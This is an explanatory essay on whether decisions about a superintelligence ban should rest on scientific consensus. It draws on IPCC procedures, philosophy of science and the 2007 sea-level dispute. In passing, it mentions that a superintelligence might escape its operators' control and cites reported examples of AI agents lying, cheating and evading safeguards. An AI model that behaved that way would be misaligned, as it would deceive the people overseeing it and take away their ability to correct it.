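# Scientific consensus or a map of disagreement: how to assess AI risk and decide on a superintelligence ban

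## Consensus assessment and the proposed superintelligence ban

The Statement on Superintelligence is an open letter about artificial intelligence (AI), launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technologies. Its signatories want to prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people will do so "safely and controllably", along with "strong public buy-in". *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) is a discussion forum post from 22 October 2025 that shares the text. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) is FLI's press release, which includes the full text and is dated March 2026 on the institute's website.

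The letter's preamble, reprinted in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, defines superintelligence as AI that does much better than every human at "essentially all" mental tasks. FLI's press release uses a looser definition, with "most" in place of "essentially all". A system that beat every person at most tasks but failed at the rest would meet only the press release's definition.

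The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed the statement. So did Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. thezvi counted 32,214 signatories soon after the launch. FLI also released a US poll. Hardin reports that 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development.

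Some early criticism was about the letter's conditions. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, said he would not have commented on a letter that simply opposed superintelligence forever, but the "until proven safe" clause worried him because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, had thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball, and agreed that the letter was not a detailed policy. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of an open letter, but it leaves open who would count as a scientist for this purpose, how many would have to agree, and on exactly what.

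### How the IPCC reaches agreement

Governments can already use scientific assessments to find out what scientists agree on. In an assessment, experts conduct an organised review of existing research to inform public decisions. The best-known assessments are those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988. The IPCC reports on the state of knowledge in cycles that take several years, drawing on published research rather than doing its own. For the seventh cycle, now under way, the IPCC (2026) has appointed 664 authors from more than 100 countries.

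Work begins with an outline, which member governments must approve. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), governments and observer organisations then nominate experts, and the elected officers of each Working Group choose the authors from these lists and from other experts whose publications they know. The officers aim for a mix of scientific views, regions, experience and gender. Outside experts comment on the authors' first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Each chapter normally has two to four Review Editors, who help keep the account balanced and complete.

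*Scientific Consensus-seeking* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes deliberation within chapter teams as informal and unstructured, and remarks that researchers have paid little systematic attention to how it produces agreement. Chapter authors must identify differing views that have significant scientific or technical support, along with the arguments for them. According to *Aspiring to consensus* (Skea, 2025), a presentation by the IPCC's chair, lead authors must also record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus.

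Authors grade their findings in a fixed vocabulary. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the version for the fifth cycle, and the sixth report has terms of the same kind. A team first judges the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the degree of agreement (low, medium or high). From these it derives a level of confidence, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Confidence in this sense is a qualitative judgement, and readers should not take it for a probability. If the team can also quantify an outcome, and its confidence is high or very high, it may use a second set of words that do stand for probabilities:

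| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

IPCC authors may not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they are to say so. They may state a finding as fact when the evidence for it is overwhelming. Skea notes that in 1995 the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on climate, and that by the sixth report human influence on warming was "unequivocal". De Pryck and Hulme point out that the IPCC expressed low confidence in the same report about whether, and how fast, Antarctic ice sheets might add substantially to sea-level rise. An IPCC report therefore contains many separately graded findings, some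 firm and some highly uncertain.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn author teams that members tend to converge on a view and then become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an individual assessment before the discussion starts.

Governments "accept" the chapters, meaning they judge them comprehensive, objective and balanced. Acceptance involves no line-by-line discussion between scientists and governments (IPCC, 2024), and the cover of an accepted report must carry the words "but not approved in detail". To "approve" the short Summary for Policymakers, however, governments must agree on every line.

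*Governmental Approval* draws on De Pryck's observation of IPCC plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022. An approval session usually lasts a week. The authors sit on a podium, the chair opens a sentence for discussion, and delegates take the floor. If a few remain unsatisfied, they join the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many do, the chair sends the sentence to a contact group, which can meet for days under two government delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Once the objectors are content, the sentence returns to the plenary and passes when nobody asks to speak. If delegates cannot find wording that the authors also accept, they can delete the sentence, or let it stand and note the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes.

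The authors have some power, since changing the text without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. During work on the fifth cycle's Synthesis Report, delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached an agreement the next day.

The principles of the IPCC (2013) require everyone to make their best efforts to reach consensus, and where they fail, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". De Pryck and Hulme describe this as a right to issue a minority report, a formal statement of dissent that appears with the main conclusion, and say it is rarely used. Skea gives some examples. In 2007, Austria disowned a sentence on the future share of nuclear power, and Tuvalu questioned a reference to the "low costs" of forest projects, both in footnotes. Saudi Arabia and the United States attached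 longer reservations to the special report on 1.5°C of warming. According to De Pryck, such dissents are rare partly because delegates dislike seeing their country named in the summary and usually ask for a note in the minutes instead. All four dissents came from governments. A scientist who disagrees with a chapter depends on its lead authors to describe the disagreement in the text.

Governments also try to settle the IPCC's timetable by consensus, and they are deadlocked. In October, Varadhan (2026) reported in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* that the dispute over when to publish the seventh assessment had lasted nearly three years. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that in early December countries agreed on a budget for the coming year but put off the timetable again. An assessment that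 governments must agree on can be delayed for reasons that have little to do with the science.

### What "consensus" can mean

Consensus is general agreement among relevant experts, but the word can refer to a text that a group agrees to publish or to the beliefs its members hold. The text and the beliefs can differ. For example, the United States approved the summary of the 1.5°C report, then put on record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. De Pryck and Hulme cite the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who distinguishes a group's collective belief from the range of beliefs among its members, and Steve Fuller, who distinguishes agreement reached by deliberation from agreement that arises because people happen to think alike. The method of assessing consensus also matters, because a survey counts beliefs while an approval session produces a text.

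De Pryck and Hulme also distinguish consensus as a product from consensus as a process. The product is a published statement that every participant can accept, and it tends towards what they call the "lowest common denominator" of expert opinion. The process is the negotiation between people who interpret the same theory or evidence differently. A group can negotiate at length and still publish much of its disagreement.

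Observers of the IPCC have not settled whether its reports offer a consensus or a map of disagreement. Paul Edwards, a historian of climate science, has described them both ways. In 1997 he and the climatologist Stephen Schneider wrote of a "lowest common denominator consensus view". In 2010 he wrote that the IPCC "brings controversy within consensus", and so captures "the full range of expert opinion". The dispute over sea level in the 2007 report shows why the difference matters. The chapter team discounted new, still uncertain work on the movement of ice sheets, and the climate scientist James Hansen complained that the resulting projections were too conservative. A report that aimed for the full range of opinion would have included the higher possibilities, with the reasons for and against them.

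De Pryck finds both ideas in the approval sessions. Some participants want to narrow the text to its most robust and unanimous conclusions, while others want wording that balances many perspectives and keeps every country's support. The sixth report was written under instructions to seek the "full range of views", but nobody explained how to do so. The Statement on Superintelligence is even vaguer, because "broad scientific consensus" could mean a negotiated text, a survey result or a general impression of what researchers think.

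### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

How much agreement to expect among experts depends on what they can know. In *Keep it complex* (2010), Andy Stirling distinguishes four states of knowledge (risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance) and argues that advisers too often treat them all as risk. Stirling, a science policy scholar at the University of Sussex, has served on official advisory committees, including one on genetically modified crops.

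He uses "risk" for situations in which people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them. Airline safety is one example, because a long record of flights shows how often accidents happen. The error rate of a speech-to-text program is another, as long as its users speak roughly like the people in its test recordings.

Under uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. Stirling takes this strict meaning from the economist Frank Knight, who set it out in 1921. A couple with a new mortgage know that interest rates may rise or fall over the next twenty-five years, but nobody can give them reliable odds. Whether a superintelligent system would escape its operators' control is uncertain in the same way, because there is no record of such systems from which to calculate a frequency. Any percentage an expert gives is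 therefore a judgement, though it may be a thoughtful one.

Ambiguity is disagreement over which options and outcomes matter. When a town argues about a bypass, one resident counts the minutes saved and another the woodland lost, and a better traffic forecast will not resolve their disagreement. The preamble to the Statement on Superintelligence similarly combines concerns about economic obsolescence, loss of dignity and freedom, national security and human extinction. Two researchers could share every forecast about a system and still disagree about whether it is safe, because one asks only whether humanity survives and the other asks whether people keep a say in their future. Stirling notes that "is this safe?", "what is safest?" and "is this worse than what we have now?" are separate questions, so an expert committee that answers one has not answered the others.

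That leaves ignorance, which covers outcomes that nobody has foreseen. Stirling's example is halogenated hydrocarbons, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. They seemed inert and harmless, and scientists were late to discover that they were damaging the ozone layer. In AI, ignorance covers every kind of failure missing from safety researchers' lists. A test can look only for problems its designers have thought of, so a system could pass every test and still cause a kind of harm that no one had considered.

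A single problem can move between these states. *Rethinking Disease Preparedness*, which applies the scheme to epidemics, describes how an outbreak can look like a manageable risk at one moment and leave people in ignorance at another, whether or not they admit it. More research can turn some uncertainty into risk, but it does much less to resolve ambiguity, where people disagree about what to value.

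### The problem with the first condition

A single verdict, such as "this is safe", is one conclusion that experts present as the answer of science as a whole. It suits a question of risk, where the possible harms and their probabilities are known. The Statement's signatories want scientists to agree that superintelligence will be developed "safely and controllably", but nobody can calculate the probabilities involved, people understand "safely" differently, and there may be harms nobody has thought of.

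Critics of single verdicts come largely from science and technology studies (STS), which studies how people make scientific knowledge and how societies and governments use it. Many of them think experts should often decline to give a single collective answer to questions of this sort. Stirling would have experts set out several reasonable interpretations, each with its assumptions. FLI's signatories would end the ban only if there is "broad scientific consensus", which looks very much like the kind of answer these scholars advise experts not to give.

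## The case for a single agreed verdict

Experts can agree and still be wrong, so defenders of consensus have to explain why agreement should count in a claim's favour. Philosophers of science have tried to work out when it should. A separate defence is that governments need a shared account of the facts to start from, since few officials can judge the research themselves. Both arguments now appear in proposals for AI.

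### When agreement is evidence

The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that agreement supports a claim only if knowledge explains the agreement better than the alternatives do. People may agree by luck, like someone who reads the right time off a broken watch, or because they share a bias or the same misleading evidence. They may also have decided to present a united front. In 1956, leading US geneticists published an agreed report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject. Miller thinks knowledge is likely to be the better explanation when the experts share standards, have several converging lines of evidence and come from varied backgrounds.

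Sharing standards, which Miller calls "social calibration", means using key terms in the same sense and accepting the same kinds of evidence. Delegates at a 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo agreed on a text that left phrases such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation, so their agreement showed little about what they believed. Surveys can have the same problem. Peter Vickers, a philosopher who wants to measure scientific consensus by polling scientists, tried out a question about the colour of grass. Some colleagues replied that colour is an objective property of grass and others that only light exists physically, and Coda Story describes the resulting data as nearly worthless. Respondents to a poll on whether superintelligence is "safe" could easily interpret that word just as differently.

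Experts do not have to agree on everything. Physicists dispute what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same mathematics. Miller would say they have a consensus on the theory's predictions but not on its meaning.

Converging evidence matters because every method has its own faults. If a pattern shows up under several types of microscope, the microscopes probably did not create it. Miller asks only for "apparent" convergence, since scientists have no agreed way of combining different kinds of evidence. The evidence meets this standard as long as nobody is ignoring or suppressing results that seem to conflict with the rest.

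Miller defends the condition of social diversity with a thought experiment about passive smoking. Suppose scientists agree that it does not cause lung cancer, and population studies and chemical analyses both support them. Then they learn that tobacco companies helped pay for all the studies. The evidence looks as varied as before, but the funding now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. Miller would want the consensus to include researchers without such funding, and non-smokers as well as smokers. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga objects that stricter methods of assessing evidence could serve the same purpose, and that too much diversity makes the evidence harder to assess.

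Even a varied group can go wrong if different influences push its members the same way. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. An influential 1954 paper seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and drug companies could earn more from selling antacids for years than from a single course of antibiotics. To support the bacterial theory, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria in 1984 and cured himself with antibiotics. He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

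A consensus can meet the conditions fully or only partly. One that fails them may still be correct, but then the experts' agreement gives an outsider no extra reason to believe it.

### A numerical example

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and five experts each judge such claims correctly 80% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, all five will say it is true about 33% of the time when it is true (0.8⁵) and 0.03% of the time when it is false (0.2⁵). So if all five say it is true, the probability that it is true rises to 99.9%.

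Now suppose that all five experts are repeating the result of one test, which is right 80% of the time. Their agreement is no stronger evidence than the test itself, however many experts join in. The philosopher Alvin Goldman similarly argues that agreement among people who blindly follow a guru carries no more weight than the guru's own opinion.

Real groups are usually somewhere in between. Suppose the experts judge independently, except for a 5% chance that a flaw in their common training or data makes everyone say "true" whether or not the claim is true. If all *n* experts say "true", the probability that the claim is true is A / (A + B), where A = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8ⁿ and B = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ.

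| How the experts reached their view | Five agree | Twenty agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| By repeating one test | 80% | 80% |
| Independently, with a 5% chance of a shared flaw | 88% | 55% |

The fall to 55% occurs because twenty independent people who are each right 80% of the time will all be right only about 1% of the time. When all twenty agree, the shared flaw is the more likely explanation, so their agreement is very weak evidence that the claim is true.

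So perfect agreement is not always the best sign, and another of Miller's calculations shows that it is also too much to ask for. If each of 100 people is 95% likely to believe a claim, the chance that all 100 believe it is about 0.6%, while the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%. Scientists have a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, although a few deny it. The word "broad" in the Statement on Superintelligence is therefore sensible.

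Large assessments struggle to meet Miller's conditions. De Pryck and Hulme observe that the IPCC covers many disciplines with different standards of evidence and chooses authors by nationality as well as expertise. An assessment of AI risk that drew on computer science, economics and security studies would have similar trouble.

### Collective scrutiny

Miller's conditions help an outsider judge an agreement that already exists. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, in *Why Should We Trust Science?* (2019), is more interested in how scientists reach agreement. She gives two reasons to trust them, since she does not think there is a single scientific method that could justify it. First, scientists study the world for a living and have a good record at it, much as plumbers have with pipes. Second, they check one another's work through peer review, criticism at conferences, and later attempts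 to build on published results. This makes it harder for one person's biases to decide what everyone accepts. Undark's *Why Trust in Science Is Critical* (2019), an interview about the book from which Oreskes's essay comes, describes accepted scientific knowledge as having "survived critical scrutiny".

*The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (Miller, 2024) lists five questions that Oreskes would ask about a scientific community before relying on its consensus. Do its members have different ideas, methods and values? Have they tried different methods and kinds of evidence? Have dissenters had ample opportunity to make their case? Is the community open to new information and able to criticise itself? Is it demographically diverse?

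Agreement that passes this test is sometimes called a "hard-won consensus". It is the most persuasive form of consensus because it comes only after open, vigorous debate, when even habitual sceptics concede that the evidence is good.

Good procedures do not guarantee a correct result, because a careful and open community may still fail to think of the right explanation. Miller now regards Oreskes's approach and his own as complementary, since hers concerns how to reach a sound consensus and his how to recognise one. The philosopher Miriam Solomon raises a deeper objection, arguing that scientists come to agree or disagree through a mixture of training, ideology and the part of the evidence each has seen. If she is right, scientists can follow every rule of good inquiry and never reach a consensus.

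### Consensus as a finding and as a target

Vickers proposes that a scientific claim is safe from future revision once at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community accepts it. He adds that scientists themselves should be kept away from this test, because they might coerce or silence colleagues to reach 95%, which would make the figure meaningless.

When a committee is instructed to agree, its members have a reason to say yes that is unrelated to the evidence. The effect is like that of the shared flaw in the table. An outside observer who counts opinions and finds 95% agreement gives no one such a reason. Miller's and Oreskes's arguments support relying on consensus found this way, but neither gives a reason to require it. The same problem could arise if a ban on superintelligence ended at a set level of agreement, because companies that wanted to build it would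 gain by producing that agreement.

The US National Institutes of Health ran conferences at which experts drafted agreed statements on medical questions. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, reports Solomon's complaint that such a statement is premature when the evidence is insufficient and redundant when it is clear. Solomon thinks the conferences could help only in between, and that they were usually held at the wrong time. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel reply that policymakers ask questions that do not come up in ordinary research, so somebody has to bring experts together to answer them. This is a good reason to convene a panel, though a weaker one for requiring its members to agree.

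### What governments need

Most people cannot settle a dispute between experts by reading the research. Miller points out in his 2024 book that if they could, they would not need to ask whom to trust. Even scientists rarely have the time or training to check work outside their own field. Outsiders can more easily learn how many specialists accept a claim, who they are and who pays them. The sociologist Harry Collins therefore advises lay people to trust a scientific consensus where one exists.

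Miller thinks officials should question an agreed verdict before acting on it. In early 2020, the British government's expert advisers agreed that lockdowns would be ineffective and impractical in the UK, and ministers initially held off imposing one. Two parliamentary committees later criticised the government for failing to challenge the advice, and saw "a degree of groupthink" in the episode.

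Collins's advice also applies only when experts already agree. If they disagree, an assessment that presents a single verdict leaves out how widely specialists accept it, information that lay readers could have used.

A more practical argument concerns negotiation. De Pryck and Hulme trace the IPCC's pursuit of consensus to a belief that governments need a jointly owned account of climate change before they can make effective policy. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a 2025 policy brief from the United Nations University, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues extend this argument to new technologies. They argue that without agreement on what AI is and what it can do, policies are liable to be "torn down and rebuilt".

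The examples given by Velasco and colleagues go back to 1955, when the UN General Assembly set up a scientific committee on atomic radiation. The committee evaluates the sources and effects of radiation and leaves standards to other bodies. Velasco and colleagues credit this arrangement for the committee's lasting authority. They also say that the IPCC's assessments made negotiations on the UN climate convention possible. On genetically modified crops, decades of studies converged on the finding that approved crops are no riskier to health than conventional ones, and the global debate now often concerns ethics and economics instead. The crop debate shows that once people accept an answer to the factual question, they can argue openly about what they value.

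However, governments do not always accept what experts agree on. More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agriculture between 2005 and 2008, and their reports favoured ecological farming and criticised industrial agriculture. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected the final assessment. Velasco and colleagues attribute the rejection to economic interests and entrenched policies.

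The strongest argument for seeking consensus is that governments need a common document to negotiate from by a certain date, even if scientists still disagree. But that document could report the disagreements. The brief's examples show that a common reference helps negotiations, not that it must give a single answer, because the brief does not compare talks that began from one verdict with talks that began from several competing views.

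### Forming a consensus on AI

Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, makes the most detailed case for scientific consensus on AI in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). He separates three tasks: generating evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus about what it shows. Researchers already generate plenty of evidence, and the International Scientific Report on AI, which Yoshua Bengio led with 96 experts, synthesises it. Bommasani finds no established process for forming a consensus, and wants the AI research conference NeurIPS to take on that task.

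NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, and Bommasani argues it has the standing to bring AI scientists together and speak for them. He considers the international AI summits too political. In 2023 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, used one to call for action on the full range of AI risks, and in 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity instead.

Bommasani proposes three cheap trials to test the idea. A standing working group would hold discussions through the year and present its conclusions at the NeurIPS conference. For one year, NeurIPS would also invite papers that help build consensus, such as surveys of scientists' views or analyses of why studies conflict. It would also stage debates on disputed questions, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

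The working group would be trying to reach consensus, so it would be useful to also run the surveys, which would measure how much researchers agree. A gap between the group's conclusions and researchers' own answers would show that the group had overstated the agreement.

Bommasani suggests starting with technical questions that delay policy. The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to evaluate their models with "state of the art" methods, but scientists have not agreed which methods those are. They also disagree about whether laws should single out models by how much computation was used to train them. These are the kind of policy questions that Kosolosky and Van Bouwel have in mind. Bommasani deliberately leaves out broader questions, such as whether it is good to regulate AI now.

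He gives three replies to the objection that AI researchers disagree too much. Climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, but reached consensus through sustained effort. People who disagree on fundamentals can still find common ground, such as the need for better measurement. They can also agree on how to reduce an uncertainty. For example, experts dispute how dangerous it is to release AI models openly, but many accept that they should assess the "marginal" risk, meaning the risk that release adds to what already exists.

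The climate precedent shows that early disagreement can end, but not that AI researchers will come to agree. The other two replies are stronger, but they change what people are agreeing on. Researchers who agree to measure marginal risk could still reach opposite answers. Such agreement would improve AI policy, but it would fall well short of a verdict that superintelligence is safe.

Bommasani concedes that the IPCC's pursuit of consensus may have led it to play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. He also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding and that many of its attendees and leaders come from industry, but he thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. Miller's passive-smoking example suggests a harder test, which is whether researchers with no financial tie to AI companies reach the same conclusions.

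He wrote before the United Nations created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Velasco and colleagues discuss the panel, which will report every year because AI can change fundamentally within months. They recommend that such bodies stay independent, avoid prescribing policy, draw on social science, local knowledge and companies' expertise, and find new ways to handle the volume of research. Annual reports will be more current than the IPCC's, but they leave less time for the long argument it can take to reach consensus.

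A 2026 essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that science is slow by design because its strict rules of evidence let people with very different starting assumptions eventually agree. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, roughly eighty years before scientists reached a consensus on it. Researchers may not have that long to agree about AI, but they now have thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and evading safeguards, and a great deal of easy research left to do. The essay suggests that as AI speeds up, scientific consensus "could be dragged along at the speed of AI".

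The essay also describes how quickly evidence can go out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which early-2025 AI tools seemed to slightly slow experienced programmers. When it studied tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to do their usual tasks without AI. A consensus built on the original result would soon have misled people.

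The essay's hope is that scientists can agree enough to support serious technical standards, even with weaker evidence than they have for climate change or the harms of tobacco. Such agreement is plausible about the behaviour of AI agents that researchers can test today. But they cannot yet test a superintelligence, so faster research on current systems may not help them agree about its safety.

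## The case that consensus hides disagreement and narrows choices

Critics of consensus claim that experts who are required to agree will hide their disagreements, and that a single verdict leads governments to consider too few options. Either claim could be true without the other. A committee might sincerely agree but ignore good options because somebody asked it about only one, or it might hide a dispute that makes no difference to any decision.

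### Why a duty to agree might hide disagreement

Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, ask whether you would trust a scientific panel's report on a question that matters to a political decision more if the panel were unanimous or if a sizeable, well-informed minority dissented. People don't expect politicians to be unanimous, and if everyone in a diverse assembly voted the same way, you might wonder whether they had all spoken freely. People judge scientists differently because they expect the same evidence to lead every scientist to the same conclusion.

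The philosophers Beatty and Moore think this expectation does harm. If outsiders treat a split as a failure, panel members have a reason to feign agreement to protect the group's authority, and the public gets a misleading account of what scientists think. Requiring unanimity also favours the status quo, since a few holdouts can block any change that depends on the panel's answer. Holdouts could likewise prolong a ban on superintelligence that lasted until scientists agreed, although the ban's supporters may see that as an advantage.

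Beatty and Moore would accept a consensus in which the dissenters felt that the panel had heard them as equals and agreed to let the majority's position stand as the group's. They call this "deliberative acceptance". It requires a minority that the others cannot easily dismiss, because arguing with such a minority tests the majority's view.

The political scientist David Guston (2006) argues in *On consensus and voting in science* that a scientific body is not fully democratic if it hides its disagreements, and the interests of its members' disciplines and sectors, under a "cloak of consensus". The geneticists behind the 1956 radiation report hid both their disagreements and their interests.

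Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, thinks scientists would be more useful to politicians if they described the widest set of plausible interpretations. De Pryck and Hulme quote his objection to "forcing convergence to an allegedly unified voice". In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) argues that each side in disputes over climate change, genetically modified crops or nuclear waste can find its own legitimate scientific facts. If he is right, such disputes are partly about which facts matter, and a text that everyone can sign may leave that out.

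In a 2015 talk, the geographer Mike Hulme listed "closing-down dissenting voices" among the possible motives for seeking consensus, according to Curry's notes in *Scientists speaking with one voice* (2015). He also said that the quality of a consensus matters more than its numerical strength, and that people's trust depends on how scientists reached it. Judith Curry, a climate scientist, has long wanted the IPCC to stop seeking consensus.

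These arguments identify a motive for hiding disagreement, but they don't show how often experts act on it. The IPCC's rules require authors to describe differing views. In *Beyond consensus*, van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen (2010) accept that the chapters do so, as far as they can tell. They object that the summaries for policymakers don't show where scientists disagree. A minister would have to read the entire assessment to find out.

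### Ice sheets in the 2007 sea-level projections

The critics' best-known case is the IPCC's fourth assessment, published in 2007. Sea level rises as the oceans warm and expand, and as ice on land melts or slides into the sea. In early 2002, a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula, disintegrated in about five weeks. The glaciers behind it then sped up, apparently because the shelf had been holding them back. Ice-sheet models could not reproduce either event. This was worrying because the West Antarctic Ice Sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres.

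The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* projected that the sea would be 0.18 to 0.59 metres higher in the 2090s than in 1980–1999, across six scenarios for future emissions. The table heading described the figures as a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The projections were based on the assumption that ice would keep flowing from Greenland and Antarctica at the rates observed between 1993 and 2003.

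On the next page they explained that this left out any increase in the extra flow. If that flow increased in proportion to global temperature, the upper ends of the ranges would rise by another 0.1 to 0.2 metres. They could not exclude larger values, but they thought scientists understood the process too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper bound. In the full report, the IPCC (2007) acknowledged that there was "no consensus" about how the flow of Antarctic ice might change.

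In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues objected that the emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from extremes. Michael Oppenheimer was an IPCC lead author. The IPCC's third assessment, in 2001, had given a range of 0.09 to 0.88 metres for sea-level rise, and the upper bound had since fallen just as new observations gave more cause for concern. In extracts reprinted in Grist, they suggest that the IPCC could have explored the missing risk by analysing past observations or by questioning experts individually.

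They saw the same problem elsewhere. The 2007 warming projections included feedbacks between the climate and the carbon cycle, but mostly from models that omitted carbon in permafrost. Before scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, assessments of the ozone layer had played down chemical reactions that turned out to be crucial, even though some researchers were already concerned about them.

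The climate scientist James Hansen thought the problem began before anyone wrote an assessment. John Mercer had warned in 1978 that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. Hansen (2007) recalls that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and suspects that researchers who urged caution about such warnings found it easier to get funding. On this account, experts would understate the danger even if nobody asked them to agree.

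Hansen also showed how much depended on the assumed rate of growth. If the ice sheets add one centimetre to sea level in the decade from 2005 and the amount doubles every decade, the total after nine decades is about five metres. Hansen could not prove that the loss would double at that rate, but the IPCC's example of an extra 0.1 to 0.2 metres also relied on an assumption, that ice flow would grow in step with temperature.

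O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, examined IPCC documents and interviewed people involved. They attributed the missing projection mainly to new data. In its third assessment, the IPCC had judged West Antarctica stable until 2100, and observations had since undermined that view without providing a model to replace it. The way the IPCC had organised its chapters and chosen its writing teams made the uncertainty harder to handle.

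Their interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, according to the extracts in Curry's *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). Other teams on the fourth assessment managed to publish wide ranges without much agreement, including the climate sensitivity team and Working Group II, which gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level. Curry saw no "shenanigans" by the scientists, only a failure to explain clearly what had changed since the third assessment.

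This weakens the claim that a duty to agree produces false agreement, because the authors openly admitted that they did not agree. But they treated the lack of consensus as a reason to leave the ice out of the headline number, so anyone who read only that number would have missed the disagreement.

Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group responsible for the projections, defended them with several colleagues in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They called the criticism misleading and pointed to the warnings in the summary. The summary also explained that its range was narrower because better information was available about some contributions to sea level, and noted that the 2001 range would have been similar if the 2001 report had treated uncertainty in the same way.

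In *Response*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) replied that readers notice numbers and often ignore qualifications. People frequently quoted the maximum of 59 centimetres without its qualifications. By then the two sides agreed that the IPCC had disclosed the omission and were arguing about whether it had done so prominently enough. Oppenheimer and his colleagues have the stronger argument, since a planner deciding how high to build a sea wall needs a figure. But the IPCC's authors were right that they had no reliable upper figure to give.

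The IPCC later changed its approach. In a chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's *Processes* (2022), Jessica O'Reilly reports that guidance for the fifth assessment encouraged authors to describe the "tails", the unlikely outcomes at either end of a range. For the highest emissions scenario, the top of the likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 rose to 0.98 metres in 2013 and 1.01 metres in 2021. In 2021 the IPCC added that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres if emissions were very high.

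The underlying disagreement remains. *Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics* (Kopp, DeConto and colleagues, 2017) found that two more recently proposed mechanisms, the cracking of ice shelves by meltwater and the collapse of tall ice cliffs, made projections beyond 2050 more ambiguous. Seeking consensus did not prevent the IPCC from beginning to report the higher possibilities, but the panel did not raise its headline range until the following assessment, six years later.

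### Anchoring and climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The panel relied mainly on two climate models, which gave roughly 2 and 4 °C. Syukuro Manabe, who built one of the models, later recalled that Charney had simply allowed half a degree of error below the lower result and above the higher one.

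The IPCC kept this range in its first three assessments, although climate science changed a great deal. In 1998, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues called the range an "anchoring device". In psychology, anchoring is people's tendency to stay too close to the first number they hear, but they were more interested in why a whole community would keep a number. They argued that scientists could absorb new findings by changing what the range meant or how they justified it, without changing its endpoints.

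A fixed range was also convenient because climate modellers, researchers who studied the effects of warming, and government officials could all use it. One person might read it as the spread of model results and another as something like a confidence interval. People could therefore agree on the figures while disagreeing about their meaning, which Miller would count as a failure of social calibration. Van der Sluijs and colleagues list anchoring on earlier positions among the general drawbacks of seeking consensus.

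The range has since changed three times:

| Assessment | Climate sensitivity (°C) | Best estimate (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| US National Academy of Sciences, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 | 3 |
| IPCC, 1990 and 1995 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 |
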